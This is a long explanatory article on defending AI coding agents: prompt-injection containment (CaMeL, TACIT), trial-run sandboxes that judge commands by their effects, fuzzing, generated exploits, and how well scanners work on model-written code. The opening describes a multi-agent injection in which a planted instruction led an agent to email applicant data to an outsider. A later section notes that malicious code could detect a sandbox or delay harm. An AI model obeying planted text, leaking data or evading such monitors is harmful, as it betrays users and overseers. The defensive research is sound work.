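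Labels can also disappear between agents. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Three agents, each protected by CaMeL, shared the work, and the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both followed their programs. But the coordinator inserted the summary into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted instructions. The third agent sent the message to Julie and also emailed the data to an outsider.

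Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL in the benchmark followed this pattern. After the researchers gave agents a separate channel for data and made the interpreter reject any request whose wording depends on a tool's output, no attack succeeded.

Even with perfect labels, a program could still leak secrets indirectly. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL retries a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal a little about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version doesn't retry. Tallam and Miller add that the number of times a program contacts a website can reveal a secret number even if no message contains it. They suggest limiting loops whose length depends on confidential data.

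### Blocked tasks and written policies

CaMeL makes agents less useful even without policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on 112 tasks from an industrial maintenance benchmark and found that it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. If the project notes say that the client's address is now in the contacts file, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if the program already provides for it. The model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added it to every tool description.

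Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks were on. Their own agent always enforces its rules, yet it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. So strict enforcement need not reduce task completion this much, although the banking suite has only 16 user tasks and is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

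Someone also has to write the policies, and in CaMeL each tool has its own, written as a Python function. Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, warn that an organization with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They propose sorting actions by risk. An agent could look up calendar events after a basic check, would ask for confirmation before using untrusted data to move a file, and would need stronger approval to send an email or transfer money.

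This would reduce interruptions, but the email about the quarterly report would remain in the strictest group. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL also roughly doubles the number of language model calls, which could add more than ten seconds when the quarantined model has to read ten emails.

### Checking the flow before the code runs

An interpreter that tracks labels detects a violation only when the program reaches it, by which time earlier steps may have sent a message or changed a file. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does much of the checking before the program runs. The agent writes its scripts in the programming language Scala, and the compiler rejects any script that could leak protected data.

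TACIT relies on capabilities, which are values that grant a specific permission, such as access to one folder. A script can't write to a file without the right capability, and the compiler records which capabilities each piece of code uses. Confidential text arrives in a wrapper that accepts only code using none. If secret is such a wrapper and log is a file, the compiler treats these two lines differently:

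```scala
secret.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
secret.map(text => log.write(text))   // rejected
```

The first line computes the length of the text, and the result stays in its own wrapper. The second would copy the text into a file, so the script never starts. The compiler checks both sides of every branch, including the side a given run would skip, so it avoids the gap in CaMeL's labels.

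The agent can still work with confidential documents without having access to their text. It can send one to a separate, trusted model, which returns a summary in a wrapper. If the agent prints the summary, the text goes to the user on a separate channel, and the agent's own model receives only a row of asterisks.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They gave each of two models 120 tasks with injected instructions and 11 in which the user tried to extract the secrets. With the wrapper, neither model leaked anything. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11 of 131. The wrapper's protection didn't depend on how well the model resisted manipulation.

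The restrictions had little effect on performance. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when calling tools in the usual way. On a benchmark of real software repairs, the one model tested scored 41.7%, down from 43.3%. The compiler took less than a second per script, and on the customer service tasks the models had to retry at most 8% of their scripts.

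A team using TACIT has to trust the Scala compiler, the library that defines the capabilities, and the model that reads the confidential text. It also has to mark the right data as confidential. In the email example, the compiler would stop the agent from attaching a wrapped report to an email to any address. If nobody had marked the report as confidential and the agent had permission to send email, TACIT probably wouldn't stop it from sending the report to a replaced address, because TACIT limits what an agent may do but doesn't keep untrusted text from influencing its choices within those limits.

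TACIT's guarantee also stops applying when a script starts another program, because the Scala compiler can't examine that program. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific commands and adding an ordinary sandbox. *Flowsh* (2026) instead proposes a shell for agents that itself controls the flow of information.

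## What does a trial run show that a scan does not?

When an agent's script starts another program, a trial run executes both and records the result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a project again. The agent proposes this command:

```bash
make clean && make
```

The command `make clean` runs the instructions listed under "clean" in a project file called a Makefile. In one project these delete only the old build files, while in another they delete the source code and the project's history. A filter that checks only the command has to treat both projects alike, but a trial run on a copy of each project shows which files disappear. A scanner could read the Makefile too, but the Makefile might call a script that starts a compiled tool, and the scanner would then have to analyze all three.

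In the payroll example, a trial run also executes the formula that eval receives. But the program may fetch a different formula tomorrow, and a trial provides evidence only about the runs that took place.

Developers use four main forms of dynamic analysis:

| Form | What happens | What the developer observes | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The code runs on chosen inputs | Results and error messages | A result differs from the expected one |
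| Fuzzing | The code runs on many random or altered inputs | Crashes, running time, memory errors | A crash, a time-out or a broken general rule |
| Generated exploits | A model attacks a suspected weakness | The effect of the attack | The attack does what an attacker would want |
| Behavior recording | The code runs while a monitor logs its actions | Files, network connections and commands | An action that the task doesn't justify or a policy forbids |

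Tests, fuzzing and exploits mainly find accidental flaws. Recording what a program does as it runs is better for catching code that does harm by itself, including code from a steered agent.

### Tests in a throwaway container

A test run on a copy of the project in a throwaway container can find the flaw that neither Bandit nor CodeQL reported in the export function, the missing authorization check:

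```python
def test_intern_cannot_read_salaries(client):
    log_in(client, "intern")
    reply = client.get("/export?name=salaries.pdf")
    assert reply.status_code == 403
```

Here, client stands in for a browser, and log_in is a helper function that the company would write. The test requests the salary report as an intern and passes only if the server responds with 403, the code for a refusal. Without the authorization check, the server sends the report, so the test fails. The test catches the missing check, which the scanners didn't, because the rule that interns may not read about salaries is in the test but not in the code.

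Someone has to specify what the server should do. If an agent writes the tests by reading its own code, the tests may require the server to send the report just because the code sends it. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) warns that generated tests can reproduce a program's behavior instead of checking it against the specification. A team can reduce this risk by writing the important tests from the requirements before the agent writes the code.

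Tests reveal more if the developer also turns on runtime checkers. For languages such as C++, these report when a program reads or writes outside its own memory, even if its output is correct. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs from three language models with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming contest tasks. A static analyzer flagged 33% to 46% of each model's programs and 45% of the human ones, so the two groups looked about equally safe. But runtime checkers found violations in 9.3% of the models' programs that compiled, compared with 2.6% of the human ones.

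Ordinary tests would have stopped most of the faulty generated programs. Of the 614 that triggered a runtime checker, 600 also failed at least one test. But 27 of the 43 human programs that triggered a checker passed every test. The three models were fairly small and open, so this difference may not apply to current agents. The human results are a better reason to use runtime checkers, because they show that code can pass every test and still misuse memory.

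### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tries inputs that nobody thought to write a test for. There is usually no known right answer to check each result against, so a fuzzer looks for general signs of failure. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) uses four: the program crashes, doesn't finish in time, gives different results for the same input, or produces an impossible number, such as a negative sum of positive values.

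A fuzzer would soon find a small bug in the repaired export function. If a request has no report name, Python raises an error when the function tries to join the missing name to the folder. But the fuzzer wouldn't report that an intern can download the salary report, because the page responds normally.

Fuzzing and tests complement each other. Yang and colleagues tried both on solutions to algorithm exercises. Of the 336 solutions that contained bugs, their fuzzing system caught 67.3%, a tool that generates unit tests caught 48.6%, and the two together caught 79.5%. The researchers had asked for bad code in half of their prompts, so the figures don't show how often generated code has bugs.

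Longer testing found only slightly more faulty programs. SAFuzz, which skips programs that look safe and spends longer on risky ones, found 226 faulty programs in 141 minutes. Giving every program equal time found 19 more but took 337 minutes.

*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that combined scanning with fuzzing. It used three agents. One wrote Python code, another reviewed it for vulnerabilities, and the third fuzzed it by running it on altered inputs for up to 150 rounds. If the code crashed, it went back to the first agent for repair. Of the 65 programs the fuzzing agent processed, five crashed, and the system fixed all five. Missing or incompatible packages and permission problems kept some programs from running.

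Nunez and colleagues report that the number of vulnerable programs fell from 59 to 44 out of 121. They used Bandit for the count, and it doesn't detect whether a program crashes, so the drop is almost no help in judging the value of the fuzzing. The five repaired crashes are the relevant result, but they are too few to support much of a conclusion.

### Why random tests miss rare inputs

Suppose a flaw affects 1 input in 10,000. A single random test misses it with a probability of 0.9999. For 1,000 independent tests, the probability that all of them miss it is:

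```text
0.9999^1000 = 0.905
```

The flaw therefore escapes about 90% of the time. The chance of missing it falls only slowly as the number of tests grows:

| Random tests | Flaw in 1 of 10,000 inputs | Flaw in 1 of 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 99.0% |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 97.0% |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% | 90.5% |

A flaw this rare can still matter. On a website that receives 10,000 similar requests a day, the more common of these two flaws would be triggered about once a day. An attacker who finds the right input can trigger the flaw every time.

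Real fuzzers do better than chance. Many keep the inputs that reach new parts of a program and alter them further. But a fuzzer can execute a faulty line without triggering its fault. A line that divides by b − 7, for example, fails only when b is 7.

FFmpeg, a library that many browsers and apps use to play video, had a flaw of this sort for 16 years. According to Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos Preview model found the flaw, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it (PiunikaWeb, 2026). InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) described another FFmpeg flaw that had gone unnoticed for just as long, despite the project's extensive automated tests.

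Developers are more likely to find flaws in a trial run if they test values at the edge of what the code accepts, such as zero, an empty file or the longest permitted name. This works for flaws at predictable edges, but to find others, someone has to read the code and work out which input would trigger them.

### Trying generated exploits

An exploit test tries to prove that a suspected weakness is real. For example, a scanner may report that a visitor's text can end up in a file path, and a model then writes a request that should retrieve a forbidden file. If the request succeeds, the developer has much better evidence of the weakness than the scanner's warning.

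The attack has to run in a restricted environment. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes a system that tries each exploit in a new container, then discards the container and the attack code. Each container has a read-only file system, 512 MB of memory, one processor and a time limit of 120 seconds.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that the code is safe. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the locations of 203 known vulnerabilities and asked it to write inputs that would crash the programs. After each failure, the agent learned which parts of the program had run, so it could see whether its input had reached the vulnerable code. Even so, the best version succeeded in only 64.6% of cases. Stronger models would probably do better, since Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities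 in every major operating system and browser.

The result also depends on the software in the container. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports exploit tests on seven flaws in generated code. Six succeeded, and the seventh failed because Python 3.12 rejected the dangerous file path. The faulty pattern was still in the code, so an application running on a different Python version might not be protected.

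A successful attack can be misleading too. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a model may get its test program to compile by replacing the real code with a simplified stand-in. A successful attack on the stand-in doesn't show that the original is vulnerable. A developer should check that the test calls the real code and that the attack stops working once the flaw is fixed.

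### Attacks on code that two scanners had passed

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, used generated exploits to measure what static scanners had missed. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python samples from three security datasets. The scanners flagged 701 samples and reported nothing on the other 654.

An agent then read those 654 files and listed suspected weaknesses. The researchers ran it five times on each file and kept a weakness only if it appeared in at least three runs. Another agent wrote attacks for each remaining weakness and tried them in containers without network access, also in five separate runs. A weakness was confirmed only if the attacks produced the corresponding effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder, in at least three runs, and an error message alone didn't count.

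| Outcome | Weaknesses | Files | Share of the 654 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 394 | 235 | 35.9% |
| Confirmed | 120 | 83 | 12.7% |
| Confirmed or partly confirmed | 140 | 95 | 14.5% |

Of the remaining suspicions, 208 led to no successful attack and 46 were inconclusive. About one in eight of the files that passed both scanners therefore contained a weakness the agent could exploit.

The most frequently confirmed weaknesses were the following, with their numbers in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses:

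| Weakness | Confirmed | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Using too much memory or processor time (CWE-400) | 27 | 49 |
| A random number generator unsuitable for security (CWE-338) | 15 | 15 |
| Values that aren't random enough (CWE-330) | 14 | 14 |
| A password hash that is too quick to compute (CWE-916) | 9 | 14 |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder (CWE-22) | 7 | 35 |

Resource exhaustion and weak randomness account for 56 of the 120 confirmations. They are easy to demonstrate, but how much they matter depends on the program. A predictable random number is a serious problem in a password reset link but harmless in a quiz that shuffles its questions. The agent confirmed none of the suspected code injections, which would often be more dangerous.

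It did confirm six cases of missing authorization, the same kind of flaw as in the export function. Neither scanner had reported any flaws of this kind in the collection. But the agent had to infer who should have access, and no human expert reviewed its verdicts.

The 12.7% figure is not a good estimate for ordinary generated code. RedCode, a dataset of adversarial scenarios, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmations. In SecurityEval, whose programming tasks are more typical, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspicions. Both agents also used the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano, so the one that tested a suspicion may have shared the mistakes of the one that raised it. Pourleyli and colleagues note that the perfect confirmation rates for weak randomness are consistent with this.

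The method may also have missed weaknesses. The agent attacked only the 235 files that the model had already flagged as suspect, so the other 419 never had a trial run. The containers offered no outside services, which probably caused some attacks to fail.

The static scan took 77 seconds for the whole collection. All the stages together took about 29 hours and 96 million tokens, or roughly 21 minutes and 1.2 million tokens for each file with a confirmed weakness. A team could reasonably run all of them on a new login page, but not on every short script an agent writes during a conversation.

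### Recording what code does

Testers can record a program's behavior without attacking it or knowing what output to expect. The Open Source Security Foundation's Package Analysis project runs packages from public repositories and records which files they access, which addresses they contact and which commands they run. It also compares new versions with earlier ones, because a safe package can later become malicious. *Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022) reports that the project identified more than 200 malicious packages in one month.

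A record of what a package does during a trial run can expose a malicious package that isn't in any vulnerability database yet, but someone still has to judge whether the behavior fits the package's purpose.

Several recent systems apply this idea to agents by running each command and keeping its effects only if they are acceptable. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a simple version that saves a copy of the files before a risky command and restores it if the command reports an error. This cleans up after a failed installation, but it doesn't undo a command that deletes the wrong folder, because a successful deletion doesn't report an error.

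Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, examines a command's effects. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container without network access, and withholds the output from the agent. A monitor records changed files, attempted connections and reads of sensitive files. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves them, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

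To test whether the record of effects made a difference, Wu and colleagues used 102 dangerous tasks in which an apparently harmless tool deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin was always a mistake:

| What decided whether a command could run | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
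| Nothing | 71.6% | None |
| Claude Code's automatic mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model without any effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model with recorded effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a trial run, a cautious model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. The effects recorded in the trial run let it distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. This is the clearest evidence that a trial run can provide information that a closer reading of the command can't.

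On a more varied set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share that the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%. Caper's sandbox added about half a second to each command that the model approved, and the model's decision typically took another three seconds.

The decision to keep or undo a trial run's effects has to come before they become permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes for later review and shows the agent a summary after each command. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. YoloFS also can't take back a password that the agent has already sent to someone.

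*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) holds network requests as well as file changes, and uses a written policy instead of a model to decide which to allow. It also tracks where data came from. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and then repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, even though the commands are identical.

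Tether can't track how a program uses data internally. If a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether counts this as information passing between them. This caused false alarms in 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. Tether stopped every attack within its scope, but that scope excludes changes made through databases and background services, as well as harmful actions that break no rule about data or access.

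### What the container leaves out

Code can behave differently when the real data, passwords or services are missing. Suppose an agent writes a script that sends invoices:

```python
key = os.environ.get("MAIL_KEY")
if key is None:
    print("Would send", len(invoices), "invoices")
else:
    send_all(invoices, key)
```

The container has no key for the company's email service, so in the trial the script prints a message and ends without an error, and the line that sends the invoices never runs. On the company's server, which has the key, the same script sends them.

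A script may also stop at its first download if it has no network connection, so the monitor records nothing about the rest of the script. Sample data can hide problems too. If the container holds ten invented customers with complete records, the trial won't show how the script handles a real customer who has no address or appears twice.

Developers can fill some of these gaps with a dummy key and a fake email service that records messages without delivering them. The invoice script would then run its last line, and the developer could see how many messages it tried to send and to whom. But a fake service responds only in the ways its developer planned. The real one might time out after accepting half the messages, and the script might then send all of them again.

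Malicious code can also do nothing harmful during a trial and cause harm later. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could try to detect the sandbox, delay the harmful action or split it across several commands that each look harmless. Their benchmarks included no such attacker, so Caper may perform worse against a determined attacker than its results on hidden but simple harm suggest.

When Caper approves a command, it keeps the trial's result instead of running the command again, so the file changes that remain are the ones the model reviewed. Keeping the result doesn't help with product code, which will run many more times on other computers with data that the trial didn't include.

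## How well do scanners work on generated code, and does acting on their findings make it safer?

How much a team gains from scanning depends on how often its agent writes insecure code and how many of the flaws the scanner finds. Published rates of insecure code vary widely, mainly because researchers set different tasks and judge security differently.

### Pass rates with a scanner as the judge

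Veracode, which sells code scanners, has published test results since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do. There are secure and insecure ways to write it, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then uses its own static scanner to judge whether the result is secure.

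The average pass rate was 55% in the first report and 56% in July 2026, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October, Veracode (2026) announced a rise to 62%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the October results for each kind of flaw with those from July:

| | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
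| Outdated cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Cross-site scripting happens when a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralizing it, so a browser may run the text as code. In log injection, a visitor's text creates a false entry in a log, for example by starting a new line. Veracode attributes the low scores on both to models' difficulty following data through a program, whereas the safe way to query a database is a familiar pattern.

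The choice of judge may also have lowered the scores. For example, the repaired export function still writes the report's name to the system log exactly as the visitor supplied it. This may let a visitor forge a log entry, depending on how the logging program treats line breaks, which the function doesn't show. A scanner that reports this code could be right or wrong, but the code would fail the test either way.

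The 44% failure rate from July is therefore the share of programs that the scanner flagged, which may differ from the share that are insecure. Estimating the second from the first requires the scanner's error rates. As a hypothetical example, if the scanner flagged 80% of insecure programs and 10% of secure ones, about 49% of the programs would be insecure. If it flagged 95% of insecure programs and 20% of secure ones, 32% would be insecure.

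The overall averages are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. If each kind of flaw has the same number of tasks, as in the spring test, the four rows should average to the overall figure. Vonk noticed that in October they average about 50%, not 62%. The spring and July results have the same problem, since their rows average 49%. Veracode may have used different sets of models for the two calculations. The July averages by model size, 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones, also can't combine to the overall 56%.

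Between July and October, the figures in the four rows rose by only about one point on average, while the headline figure rose by six. The October test covered 18 models and the July test 11, so part of the increase may come from the choice of models.

The best score has hardly changed in a year. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest in October, at 73%, while Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. On a test with 80 tasks, that difference of one percentage point is less than one task. Veracode gives the previous high as 68%, which contradicts its own 2025 figure.

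Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) notes that the July tests used raw models, not agents with extra tools or human review. Models that reason before they answer averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others. Models built for coding did no better than general-purpose ones.

### Pass rates with working exploits

The BaxBench benchmark tests the security of generated code by attacking it. A model writes a complete backend application, the part of a web service that runs on the server. The benchmark then starts the application in a container, tests whether it works, and runs exploits against it. An application counts as secure if no exploit succeeds. BaxBench can miss flaws that its exploits don't target, so it probably overstates how much of the code is secure.

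*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three BaxBench runs with 28 applications each. Without any reminder about security, the results were:

| How the model wrote the applications | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request, FastAPI framework | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Agent, FastAPI framework | 23 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Agent, Flask framework | 24 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

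Between 57% and 64% of the applications were both working and secure. The agents did about as well as the direct request, and the difference of one or two applications could easily be chance. The count for the direct request is also somewhat inflated, because five of its 28 applications received no security assessment, and at least three of those worked and so counted as secure.

Other models do much worse. Lunghi and colleagues ran 84 of BaxBench's Python tasks and found that 38.9% of the applications from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, an open-weight Chinese model, both worked and were secure. Two older models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family reached 10.3% and 4.8%.

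Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reported on a study by Ilya Kabanov that used two other measures on 200 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, while an earlier generation solved 44% to 61%. Only 24% to 36% of the newer models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, a security company, funded the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

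These rates can't be averaged, because the sets of tasks differ in how often they lead models to write insecure code. But all of them show that a large share of working code is insecure, even when it comes from recent models, so scanners have plenty of flaws to find.

### Comparing scanners with an independent judge

To measure how many of those flaws a scanner finds, someone has to decide which programs are insecure without using the scanner. Lunghi and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and the two Qwen models, which have 14 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They chose three Python benchmarks on which they expected the scanners to perform very differently:

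| Benchmark | Tasks | How scanners respond to typical solutions | Who decides what is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | They rarely report anything | Security tests written for each task |
| BaxBench | 84 | Their most common finding contradicts the task | Exploits against the running application |
| RiskyPy | 73 | They flag most solutions | A language model |

The researchers ran Bandit and Semgrep on every program and counted a program as flagged if either tool reported a sufficiently serious finding. They then looked only at programs that worked, because a broken program is useless even if it has no vulnerability.

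DeepSeek's results on BaxBench show what the scanners' verdicts were worth there. Over three runs, the model produced 166 working applications. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 35 | 57 |
| Not flagged | 46 | 63 | 109 |
| Total | 68 | 98 | 166 |

These counts give the following precision and recall:

```text
precision = 22 / 57 = 38.6%
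recall    = 22 / 68 = 32.4%
```

The scanners' precision of 38.6% was slightly below the 41.0% of all working applications that were insecure. Among the applications without a finding, 42.2% were insecure. Drawing 57 applications at random would have yielded about 23 insecure ones on average, compared with the 22 that the scanners found. For these applications, a finding therefore did not help predict whether an attacker could get in.

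The main cause was a single Semgrep rule that flags servers that accept connections from outside their own computer. BaxBench's applications have to accept such connections because the tests connect from outside the container. The rule therefore flags many applications for a setting that is unrelated to whether the exploits work.

### Why recall ranges from 4% to 94%

On the other two benchmarks, the scanners failed in different ways. For DeepSeek, the counts over three runs were:

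| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Flagged | Insecure and flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 215 | 12 | 9 | 75.0% | 4.2% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 68 | 57 | 22 | 38.6% | 32.4% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 96 | 189 | 90 | 47.6% | 93.8% |

On SecEvalPlus, the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the working but insecure programs, depending on the model. Even perfect repairs of every finding would have left more than 94% of these programs insecure. Like the missing authorization check in the export function, many of the weaknesses in this benchmark have no pattern in the code that a rule could match.

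Recall was very high on RiskyPy because its developers kept a task only if Bandit or Semgrep had flagged another model's solution to it. The 79% recall reported for Meta's CodeShield comes from a test with the same bias, so neither result is a good guide to recall on code chosen without a scanner.

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that findings are barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code. For RiskyPy, this slightly understates the scanners' performance. They flagged 189 of DeepSeek's 211 programs, but only 96 of the 211 were insecure, so at most 51% of the flagged programs could have been insecure. In fact 48% were, compared with 27% of the unflagged programs (6 of 22). A clean result was therefore some evidence that a program was secure, but it was too rare to be of much use. Blocking every flagged program would have stopped 90 insecure programs and 99 secure ones.

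A team can do the same calculation for its own agent. It needs a sample of generated programs, including some that the scanner passed, and a person or an exploit test to judge whether each one is secure. If programs with findings are insecure about as often as programs without them, the scanner is not helping to tell secure programs from insecure ones.

### Giving the findings back to the model

Many systems return a scanner's findings to the model and ask for a repair. Lunghi and colleagues compared several ways of doing so:

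| Method | What happens after a finding |
|---|---|
| Steering | The model rewrites the code from the flagged line on, with the finding in its prompt |
| Comment | The program goes back to an earlier comment and adds the finding there as another comment |
| FDSP | The model turns the report on a finished program into several possible fixes, tries them, and repeats this until the scanner reports nothing |
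| PromSec | A separate neural network guides rewrites toward fewer findings, and the model never receives the report |
| Self-Refine | The model criticizes and revises its own program without a scanner |

Steering and Comment, the early checks described above, run Semgrep while the model is writing. FDSP and PromSec, from other researchers, run Bandit on finished code. Self-Refine is the control, since it shows how much a model can gain just by revising its work.

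DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy were the most favorable in the study:

| Method | Working | Secure | Working and secure | Output tokens compared with no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 1.0 times |
| Comment | 81.3% | 60.3% | 45.7% | 1.9 times |
| Steering | 82.2% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 1.7 times |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 9.8 times |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 59.4% | 44.7% | 24.1 times |
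| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 18.3 times |

Steering raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 52.5% to 64.4%, a gain of about 9 of the 73 tasks. It made many more programs secure, but it also broke some that had worked. FDSP did slightly better overall but used almost six times as many tokens as Steering.

Self-Refine, which uses no scanner, came within a point of Steering. Much of the improvement may therefore come from giving the model another pass at security rather than from the scanner's findings. But Steering used less than a tenth as many tokens.

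Steering saved tokens but not time. DeepSeek normally needed 2 seconds for a RiskyPy program. With Steering it needed 19 seconds, almost 10 times as long, because Semgrep ran after every line and each finding required a new request to the model. With FDSP it took about 8 times as long as normal. A user waiting for an answer may care more about the 19 seconds than about the cost of a few hundred tokens.

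The gain did not carry over to the other models or benchmarks. These are the shares of working and secure programs without guidance and with Steering:

| Model | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 31.4% → 34.8% | 38.9% → 28.6% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 12.9% → 14.0% | 10.3% → 10.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 9.3% → 6.4% | 4.8% → 3.6% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

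Of these changes, only DeepSeek's gain on RiskyPy and its loss on BaxBench are statistically significant. No method significantly improved either Qwen model on any benchmark. There were too few findings to act on in SecEvalPlus. RiskyPy had many, but the Qwen models often broke the program while trying to remove them.

### What happened when the finding was about eval

The study also tracked what became of individual findings. Semgrep's rule against eval interrupted the models in 33 programs from DeepSeek, 63 from the larger Qwen model and 19 from the smaller one:

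| Outcome | DeepSeek | Larger Qwen | Smaller Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insecure program became secure and still worked | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| A working program broke | 0 | 23 | 6 |
| The finding disappeared, but the program was still insecure | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| The finding remained, or the program had been secure anyway | 6 | 32 | 11 |
| The program had not worked without guidance either | 0 | 5 | 1 |

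The difference makes sense because removing eval is only part of the repair. If a program uses eval to calculate what a user types, the model also has to write a replacement, such as the small evaluator for numbers and four operators, and connect it to the rest of the program. The Qwen models often removed eval but failed to build a working replacement.

Replacing Python's standard XML parser is much easier. XML is a format for structured data, and a malicious XML file can exploit features of the standard parser. The defusedxml package provides a hardened version, so the repair can be as small as one line:

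```python
from xml.etree import ElementTree      # flagged
from defusedxml import ElementTree     # replacement
```

This was the only rule that helped more than one model. DeepSeek fixed 30 of 99 programs and broke 2, while the larger Qwen model fixed 9 and broke 6.

The larger Qwen model has five times as many parameters as the smaller one but did no better on eval, so size alone does not explain the difference. DeepSeek is also newer and comes from another company, so the study can't show what made it more capable. The counts for DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model include three runs of the same tasks, so 21 out of 33 is weaker evidence than it would be from 33 different tasks.

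The results suggest that a team that bans eval in generated code can reasonably send eval findings to a capable model to fix, provided the team tests the program afterward. With a weaker model, the ban may mostly produce broken programs. The scanner's severity rating is a poor guide to which findings to send. Semgrep rates the eval rule as a warning and the rule against shell=True as an error, but DeepSeek fixed only 4 of 45 programs flagged for shell=True and broke 5. Sending only errors would have withheld the eval finding, which helped DeepSeek most.

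### When a model follows a mistaken finding

The Semgrep rule about outside connections, which made the findings on BaxBench uninformative, caused more damage when the findings went back to the models. In a Flask application, the setting is part of the line that starts the server:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")      # accepts connections from outside the container
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")    # accepts connections only from inside it
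```

The BaxBench tasks require the first version, and Semgrep flags it. The prompt's instructions were to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of 83 cases where the unguided application had worked, the models removed the required setting anyway.

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share with a successful exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this may not mean better security, because a server that refuses all outside connections blocks users as well as exploits. With FDSP, only 2.4% of DeepSeek's applications still worked.

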